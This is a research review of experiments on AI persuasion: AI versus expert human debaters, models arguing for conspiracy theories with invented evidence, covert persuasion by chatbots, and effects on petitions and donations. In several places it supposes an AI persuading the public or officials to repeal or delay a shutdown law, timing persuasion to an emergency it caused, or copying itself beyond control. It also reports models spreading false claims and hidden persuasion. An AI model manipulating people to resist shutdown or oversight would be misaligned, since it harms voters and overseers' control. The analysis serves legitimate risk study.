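A skilled human in conversation is a harder test for an AI to beat than an advert, because the human can answer back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, moved people by about 13 points more than the control conversation.

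| Human persuaders | Who they were | Average shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | The best 87 of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international contests, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

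The debaters voted on which policies to use, had three weeks' notice, and spent about eight paid hours on research. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did against the AI, and the top performer won £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 3.1 to 6.1. That figure compares the debaters with the AI's average across three experiments. They were 6.0 points behind the AI in their own experiment.

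Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of the 275 humans in the first two experiments was, and even the best, at 9.9 points, was 4 points below the AI. The AI also got more people to switch sides. Of those who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of humans.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the humans. Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, an increase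 of roughly half. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked much better. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write about 55 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

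The AI therefore beat the debaters through speed and volume, and its win gives no reason to think that it had discovered arguments humans could not. It would still be useful to a campaign, because even when slowed down it equalled some of the best debaters in the world, and a campaign can run as many copies of it as it can pay for.

In the fourth experiment, the AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, and part of its effect on opinions was still measurable five to ten months later.

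### Do more claims persuade more people?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of fact-checkable claims it made, whether true or false. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

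Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account. Those who talked with the slowed-down AI rated it about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much. They also thought it seemed more human.

In the earlier *Science* study, prompts that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, at a rate of about 0.3 points per claim. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the slowed-down AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. Each extra claim may add less when there are already many. Hackenburg and colleagues assume something like this in their later study, where they treat a doubling of claims as having the same effect whether it is from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40.

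Most of this evidence is correlational. Persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways, such as how fluent or confident they are. The comparison with experts included one direct experimental test, in which the AI was slowed down. The slowed-down AI also wrote shorter messages and made fewer claims, so any of these three changes could have made it less persuasive. The result is good evidence that the changes mattered in combination, but weaker evidence that the number of claims was responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words. A better test would randomly assign an AI to make few or many claims in messages of the same length, sent at the same speed.

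Even if claims are what persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each one might persuade a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

Some evidence also counts against the account. Argyle reports that forbidding the AI to use facts in the *Nature* study made it much less persuasive. Chen and colleagues reply that such a ban could make a model worse in other ways. In their own conversations, heavier use of named sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved, which may be why their information prompt brought no overall benefit. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone sign a petition, had the strongest relationship with how far people moved. This too is only a correlation, and a chatbot might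 suggest a petition only to someone who already seemed won over. The two teams also measured slightly different things, since a conversation can contain many checkable claims without citing a source.

Participants were poor at judging whether claims were true. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied. False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from the false ones.

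### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, an AI might promote a falsehood as easily as it corrects one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In all but one experiment, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

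| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |
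| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |

GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, with or without its safeguards. Claude, Gemini and Grok did both more effectively. On average, debunking had no clear advantage over promotion, but it produced large shifts in belief more often. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

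The standard safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference to its ability to promote conspiracy theories. When Costello and colleagues added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, that ability fell by roughly two-thirds, while the model remained about as good at debunking the theories. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try. It often began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, which reduced belief in it.

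In the remaining conversations, the AI still persuaded people, by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. For example, a model can mention every odd coincidence around an assassination and leave out the ordinary explanations. Fact-checking each statement would not catch the omissions.

GPT-5.2 showed restraint without any extra instruction. When it was asked to promote conspiracy theories and given permission to lie, it argued against them in most cases, and belief in them fell by 14 points. A company can therefore build this restraint into a capable model, but a propagandist could switch to a model that lacks it. An instruction to be accurate is even easier to get round, because whoever writes the instructions can leave it out. Neither safeguard would help much against an AI that was deceiving people for its own reasons.

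The instruction might also have less effect in an argument about policy. In the *Science* study, telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, perhaps because most political positions have enough facts to support them. The case against AI regulation probably has enough too.

The conspiracy beliefs were easy to reverse. After the conversations with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI rebutted each of the first AI's false claims. Belief dropped by 19 points, ending about 6 points below where it started. The conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came within minutes from a model that had read the whole conversation, and participants could not skip it. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never see a correction.

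People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations that promoted the theory raised this proportion by at most 9 points, and that increase could have been due to chance. A campaign that relied on converts to spread its message might therefore stall, at least when people would be embarrassed to be wrong about it.

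Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more changed their views more in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. Age and political identification made no reliable difference.

### What paid, willing participants can show

These experiments are most reliable as comparisons. Most participants were randomly assigned a model, prompt or persuader, so the differences in results are unlikely to come from differences between the people. The participants were not a perfect cross-section of the public, but reweighting the *Science* study's sample to match the British population by age, sex and education barely changed its results. The researchers expect comparisons between methods to hold up better outside the survey than the exact number of points by which opinions moved.

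Participants might have been trying to please the researchers. In the *Nature* study, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and some may have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness would not explain effects that persist for months. This is a fair reply for the part of the effect that persisted, but politeness could still have inflated the rest.

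The experiments cannot show how many people would have such a conversation without being asked, because participants had already set aside the time and the researchers chose the subject. The most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and somebody with no interest in politics would avoid conversations like that. People who would never sign up for a study might also react differently if an AI reached them.

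Hackenburg and colleagues list further limits to their study. All their conversations were in text, and humans might be more persuasive face to face or on the phone. Their human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked with, so the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor. The study also didn't test experienced politicians or negotiators.

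Participants also usually heard only one side. Apart from the corrections in the conspiracy study, nobody argued the opposite case afterwards, as opponents would in a real fight over an AI law.

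## Does the change last, and does it lead to action?

Most of an AI's effect on policy opinions disappears within months, although people whom an AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory still doubted it two months later. AI can also get people to sign petitions and donate small sums. But the methods that change the most minds do not produce the most signatures, and the actions that researchers have tested require little effort or money.

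### How quickly the effect fades

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison between AI and expert humans. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same British policies again, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

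The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, but the margins of error are too wide to show that AI persuasion lasts longer. Either could have kept anything from almost nothing to about a quarter. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster than the humans' did, which counts against the idea that AI persuasion is unusually shallow. It might be expected to be shallow because an AI's long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster.

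Other studies followed up sooner. In the *Science* study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after one month. In a side experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and answered questions about it again three weeks later. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories, is the exception to the general pattern.

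| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* study | British political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 study | Conspiracy theories that participants believed | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, comparison with experts | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

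The results on British politics do not fit a steady rate of forgetting. If people lost 60% of the effect every month, a shift of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months. Most of the effect seems to fade early, while a small part lasts much longer, though the two studies used different models and issues.

The average does not show whether everyone kept about two points or one person in seven kept the whole change. The second outcome would be much better for a campaign that wanted a committed minority.

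### Why the conspiracy beliefs stayed changed

In the 2024 study, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received both and argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic. In the first experiment, as originally published, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. Costello and colleagues found no significant rebound after ten days or two months. If everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their old belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

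The paper has since needed correcting. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the paper misdescribed how the researchers screened participants for their analysis, and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original abstract, and still show a drop in belief of about 20% that persisted two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

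The longer delay explains only part of the difference between this study and the comparison with experts. In the *Science* study, more than half of the effect on people's political opinions had already faded after one month, while the effect on the conspiracy believers had hardly faded after two months.

Costello and colleagues suggest that the change lasted because people had thought seriously about the evidence. But the AI in the experiments on British policies also relied on facts and evidence, and its effect faded anyway. How long a change lasts may depend more on how much a single fact can settle. Someone might believe that explosives brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. Once they learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, they no longer have that reason for their belief. Support for a policy usually rests on many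 considerations, and a new fact only adds one more. If people answer survey questions by averaging whatever comes to mind, as Zaller proposed, the new fact will count for less as other considerations come to mind instead.

What people hear afterwards could also affect whether the change lasts. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory will find that newspapers, textbooks and most acquaintances agree with the chatbot, while someone who changes their mind about a tax or an immigration rule will soon hear the other side again. These studies did not track what participants heard later, so this is a guess. If it is right, beliefs in conspiracy theories that an AI promotes should fade faster than doubts it raises about them. The 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues support this only weakly, because the rebuttal that reversed the AI-induced beliefs came within minutes.

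An argument about AI regulation would involve both kinds of belief. People weigh many things when they judge whether a law's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and an AI's influence on that judgement would probably wear off. But if an AI convinced people of a factual claim, such as that no auditor has ever caught a dangerous model, and few others talked about the subject, the belief might last a long time.

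### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both the actions and the attitudes of 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant received one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to persuade some participants to sign, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and they could give up at any point.

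The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects match or exceed many from earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers.

The researchers then compared each method's effect on signing with its effect on support for the petition and found no correlation. The correlation coefficient, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasive strategies in the second. With so few data points, they could have missed a moderate relationship. The 0.05 result, for example, is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5.

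The results for individual strategies strengthen the case. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, consistent with the earlier work on claim density, but it was the worst of the eight at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and asking them for a series of increasingly firm promises raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the AI combine all the techniques did best, at 23.7. Even the worst strategy had about two-thirds the effect of the best, so a campaign would gain more by reaching more people than by perfecting its technique.

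The correlation is missing across methods, not across people, so someone who comes round to a cause may still be more likely to sign. Further analysis suggested why the effects on opinion and signing differ. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and it increased signing mainly among people who did.

An AI campaign against a shutdown law might therefore get its quickest results from people who already dislike the law. Suppose that 65% of a country supports the law and 35% opposes it, and that 1% of each side writes to a legislator. For every 100,000 people, legislators receive 650 letters in favour and 350 against. If an AI persuades another 1% of the opponents to write, the letters against rise to 700 and outnumber those in favour, even though nobody has changed their mind about the law.

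Mobilisation works less well when many people already take part. If 40% of each side voted in a referendum on the same law, opponents would need to raise their turnout above 74% to win without converting anyone. Supporters could also use AI to mobilise their own side.

### Giving money

The fourth experiment in the comparison with experts asked people to give away their own money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers from the firm or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something non-political. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Claude was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

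Compared with the control group, people who talked with the AI gave an extra 21.3% of the bonus (about 21p), while those who talked with a canvasser gave an extra 6.6% (about 7p). The AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and donors in the AI group also gave more.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 points to 1.4, with a confidence interval from 2.2 points in the canvassers' favour to 5.0 in the AI's. The charity still had the money from the first round, so persuasion can have lasting consequences even after people's motive to act fades.

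### From cheap actions to costly ones

A signature takes a minute, and the most that anyone could lose in the donation experiment was £1. In its ordinary work for Save the Children, AppcoUK had raised an average of about £36 per donor. The experiments show that an AI is better at getting small gifts by text from people who have just received a bonus, but they don't show that it could do the canvassers' usual job.

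In a few results, the AI's effect seems to shrink when the action takes more effort. In the first petition experiment, participants could also raise money for the organisation by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The AI got them to make only 2.3 extra clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out a petition on child poverty. In the 2024 conspiracy study, people who had talked with the AI became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with other believers. Their stated willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not clearly change, but it was already low and had little room to fall.

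Signing a petition in an experiment differs from making a political decision in timing as well as effort. Participants were asked to sign immediately after the conversation, whereas a voter may go weeks between a conversation and polling day and keep hearing other people's arguments in the meantime.

Voting differently takes no extra effort for someone who is going to vote anyway, so a change of opinion could carry over fairly directly to a referendum on an AI law. In a general election, the same voter would have to care more about that law than about the economy, health care and their usual party, which is a much larger change.

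These experiments are weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade officials to risk their careers or break the law. A legislator who votes to repeal a popular safety law risks losing allies and perhaps a seat, and an official who refuses to carry out a shutdown order risks dismissal or prosecution. Participants did not have to take risks like these. The experiments are better evidence about the pressure that officials might face, because many campaigns apply pressure through petitions, letters and small donations. Officials might learn to discount such pressure if they suspected that an AI had produced most of it.

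### When a short-lived change is enough

Persuasion only has to last until the vote. Suppose AI conversations reach a fifth of voters and move 10% of them from supporting the law to opposing it. If the vote is held immediately, support for the law falls by two percentage points. If opinions drift back as quickly as they did in the British experiments, the same conversations would reduce support by about 0.8 points when held a month before the vote, and by about 0.3 points when held ten months before.

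Human canvassers need weeks to visit many people, so the effect of their early visits has partly faded by polling day. An AI could hold all its conversations in the final few days, if enough people were willing to talk. Opponents would have little time to reply, unless they had planned a late campaign of their own.

In an emergency, a few days of doubt could be enough to delay a shutdown order, so it would hardly matter if the persuasion wore off later. The relevant measure would be the effect straight after a conversation. An AI that had caused the emergency could also time its persuasion to coincide with it.

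Most decisions can be reversed once opinion recovers. A new legislature can restore a repealed law, although a deadlocked one would leave it repealed. A decision is more serious if nobody can undo it, for example because an AI system copies itself beyond human control while the law is out of force. Defenders of a safeguard against this have to win every vote. If the safeguard faced ten independent votes, with a 5% chance of losing each, it would have about a 40% chance of losing at least once.

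Ordinary lawmaking offers some protection, because a bill usually takes months to pass. If a short persuasion campaign put a repeal on the agenda, its effect might fade before the final vote, and legislators would hear from the law's supporters in the meantime. A campaign to repeal an established law would have to keep opinion on its side throughout, so brief persuasion is more dangerous in a close referendum or an emergency.

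### What repeated conversations might add

A campaign could try to maintain the effect by talking to the same people again. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would maintain it or make it grow. Suppose a campaign talks to someone once a month, each conversation moves them by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. Their opinion would eventually move between about 17 points from where it started, just after each conversation, and about 7 points, just before the next. The change would not be permanent, but while the conversations continued, some of it would remain whenever a vote was called.

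The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, but it probably would not, because an AI would run short of new arguments and the people easiest to persuade would already have changed their minds. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip political arguments into people's everyday conversations for eight weeks and found no clear evidence that the effects grew, though these arguments were much weaker than a conversation devoted to the subject. On the other hand, a study of a single conversation cannot measure the influence that Barnes thought an everyday AI companion might build up.

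## What happens when people use AI on their own terms?

People who use chatbots for their own purposes seldom bring up politics. A chatbot that slips political arguments into other conversations barely changes their opinions. In a 2026 field experiment, eight weeks of this covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. A short warning can roughly halve the effect of a persuasive conversation, but a label that only identifies the speaker as an AI makes no measurable difference.

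### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, so people could use it much as they would ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to get used to the chatbot by doing ordinary tasks with it, such as planning trips. They asked people who already used another AI to bring a summary of their preferences.

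In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the 1,422 people in the stealth group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without those instructions. The remaining 632 also did, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their view of UBI.

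The covert chatbot had a good chance of persuading people about UBI. Few elected officials talk about UBI, so many people have no firm opinion on it, and it connects naturally to jobs, money and automation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

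Covert persuasion moved the stealth group's views by 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot argued, while the one open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD. On the five-point scale participants used, these are shifts of 0.05 and 0.49 points. The researchers treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a referendum, in which covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert effects are close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.034 SD runs from zero to 0.069, and the one-point change in the vote could easily be chance.

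### Why so little got through

The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it is averaged over the whole stealth group, including the 40% who never saw the chatbot mention UBI. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or roughly two mentions per person over the eight weeks.

After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the message, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and began suggesting money-related topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching as many people at the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks. Many other political subjects would have offered fewer opportunities. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

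To estimate the effect on the people whom the message reached, the researchers divided the effect on the whole group by the increase in the share of people reached. For this purpose they counted only people with whom the chatbot had clearly argued its assigned side at least once, because it sometimes mentioned UBI without doing so. Assignment to the stealth group raised that share by 51 percentage points, so the calculation is

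0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

It assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on anybody who never had such a conversation.

Limited reach therefore explains only part of the gap. If the covert arguments had worked as well as the open conversation on everyone they reached, the effect on the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. Reaching only half the group cut the effect roughly in half, and being less persuasive than the open conversation to those they reached cut it by a further factor of five.

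In a separate survey experiment, the two models that ran the service moved opinions of UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 SD when they could argue directly. But the covert chatbot typically wrote only 54 words about UBI in a conversation where it came up, whereas the open one wrote 212. If persuasion depends on supplying many facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues think, a passing remark has room for too few to be very persuasive.

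The effects grow as the conditions become more like those of a survey experiment.

| Kind of persuasion | People included in the estimate | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Covert arguments about UBI over eight weeks | The whole stealth group | 0.034 SD |
| The same | Those whom the arguments reached | 0.07 SD |
| The same | Those reached, among people whose conversations gave an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD |
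| Covert arguments about social media, in conversations that the researchers paid people to have | Everyone assigned to them | 0.17 SD |
| One open conversation about UBI | Everyone assigned to it | 0.36 SD |

The 24-hour estimate suggests that some of the influence had worn off by the final survey, but it is less reliable than the other estimates because participants' own behaviour determined who was in that group. Repeated persuasion didn't seem to increase the effect. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances they would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third predicted to give the most chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but was not persuaded any more.

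### The cost to the persuader

The covert arguments made people like the service slightly less. Compared with the control group, the stealth group agreed more strongly that the chatbot felt biased (0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). These changes are about three times as large as the change in their views of UBI.

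These differences are still small. A difference of 0.13 SD was about 0.13 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to one person in eight moving up one step, so most people probably noticed little. The stealth group trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and sent it about as many messages. People often miss a chatbot's bias when shopping, too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a model promoted sponsored products, and only 22% of users reported any bias. When the model had instructions to hide what it was doing, 15% did.

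A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and users would notice more. In the UBI experiment, people rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than a control group rated a chat about autumn. A model that predicts which replies people prefer scored the covert chatbot's replies 0.41 SD above openly persuasive replies to the same messages. A chatbot can also force a subject into unrelated conversations, as Grok did with South African politics in May 2025, but that is even easier to spot.

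These drawbacks matter most to a company that competes for users and wants to keep them for years, and would matter less to a campaign that needed only one conversation with each voter in the week before a referendum.

### How far the result applies elsewhere

Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to be harder on a more divisive subject or in a prominent election than it was in their experiment. The experiment also made persuasion easier by paying people for regular use and by including features that steered them towards economics.

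Other parts of the design held the chatbot back. The researchers deliberately kept its instructions restrained, and they gave it no extra training in persuasion, which had made some models noticeably more persuasive in the *Science* study. The chatbot also didn't use slanted sources, which might have strengthened its case. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. A determined company could therefore have a larger effect than 0.034 SD, though the experiment doesn't show how much larger.

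A persuader would have some of the same advantages with an AI law as with UBI, because few voters have firm views on such a law and it comes up naturally in discussions of automation and jobs. But a one-point shift would matter only in a very close vote.

### Does a chatbot gain influence as it gets to know someone?

Participants had used the service for only four weeks before the covert persuasion began, while many people have used the same commercial chatbot for years. An AI might be more persuasive to people who are familiar with it. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during those four weeks. Covert persuasion then shifted views by 0.060 SD among people who trusted the service and by 0.021 SD among those who did not, but this difference could be due to chance.

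Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied familiarity and personalisation directly, but for personal advice, not politics. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations. Another received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's character, habits and life. A third had no information about the user beyond the current conversation.

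People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and rated it as more competent and useful. These changes were just as large with the version that knew nothing about them. At first, users of the two personalised versions were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, perhaps because they found its familiarity presumptuous, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

The rate at which people revealed personal information in their messages did grow faster with the version that had a memory. In a test at the end, these people also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory, and they made so many comparisons that some may be due to chance.

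By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues also report that comfort with human advisers fell among people who used the version with a memory or the version that knew nothing about them. This could make a chatbot more persuasive even if its arguments got no better, because someone who consults fewer people has fewer chances to hear its claims contradicted.

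All the groups talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of using one from that of spending five days in a study about relationships. Five days is also much shorter than the companionship that worried Barnes. Still, the results suggest that time spent with the AI may matter more than the information it has about a person. That fits the *Science* study of political persuasion, where personal details added less than half a point.

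### How often people raise politics themselves

A chatbot has the best chance to persuade when the user brings up politics, because it can then argue at length without seeming odd. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures for 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

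An earlier analysis, *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, ranked politics 66th out of 189 topics, next to home furnishing. Just 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. In the UBI experiment, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterm elections, but that was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 participants over eight weeks, or nearly one for every two people. Participants were paid to use the chatbot regularly, so the number would be lower for light users.

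Interest also rises sharply around a vote. In states that held primaries in May, the political share of conversations with Claude rose by about 20%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Anthropic had put election-related use at less than 1% for the 2024 presidential election, with a spike before the vote, but that figure covers more than one day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested in July that the midterms might be the first American elections in which meaningful numbers of voters used AI to help them choose, and described Claude recommending the incumbent, Karen Bass, in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles.

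Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But in contests with little publicity, such as votes on judges or ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. The largest effect Lin and colleagues found was also on a ballot measure. People may therefore consult chatbots most where opinions are easiest to change, and shortly before the vote, when the effect has little time to fade. A referendum on an AI law could combine all of these conditions.

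However, Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably among the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to change. This is less of an obstacle to persuasion on an obscure ballot measure, because even engaged voters may not have made up their minds.

### What it costs to get people's attention

A campaign that cannot rely on people to start the conversation has to find them and hold their interest, through advertising, text messages or other means. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such obstacles to limit AI persuasion, for good and ill, for the foreseeable future.

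Getting people to take part can be difficult. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters whom researchers emailed about the UBI experiment enrolled, even though it paid. But the experiment involved months of surveys and tasks, so a campaign that wanted only a ten-minute chat should do better.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, including the expense of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional campaign methods. The estimate comes from simulations that used real-world figures. However, the researchers judged that traditional methods were much easier to expand, because nobody had a reliable way to get large numbers of voters talking to a persuasive chatbot.

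The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of each conversation divided by the share of people it persuades. In the paper's first experiment, on lower college fees for illegal immigrants, support rose by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, $48 to $74 per persuaded voter corresponds to about $6 to $10 per conversation. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested on the same issue raised support by 20.3 points, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter to between $31 and $47 if conversations cost the same. A more persuasive chatbot therefore lowers the cost, but a campaign would save just as much by finding a cheaper way to start conversations.

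In the imaginary country of 100 million voters, 65% support a shutdown law. If each conversation had the 20.3-point effect, a campaign would need to talk to about 74 million people to lower support by 15 points. At $6 to $10 each, this would cost roughly $460 million to $710 million, which a large company could afford. Finding 74 million people willing to have the conversation would be much harder. The price would also rise once the campaign had talked to the people who were easiest to reach, and the estimate leaves out opponents' replies and any fading of the effect before the vote.

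### Labels, warnings and distrust

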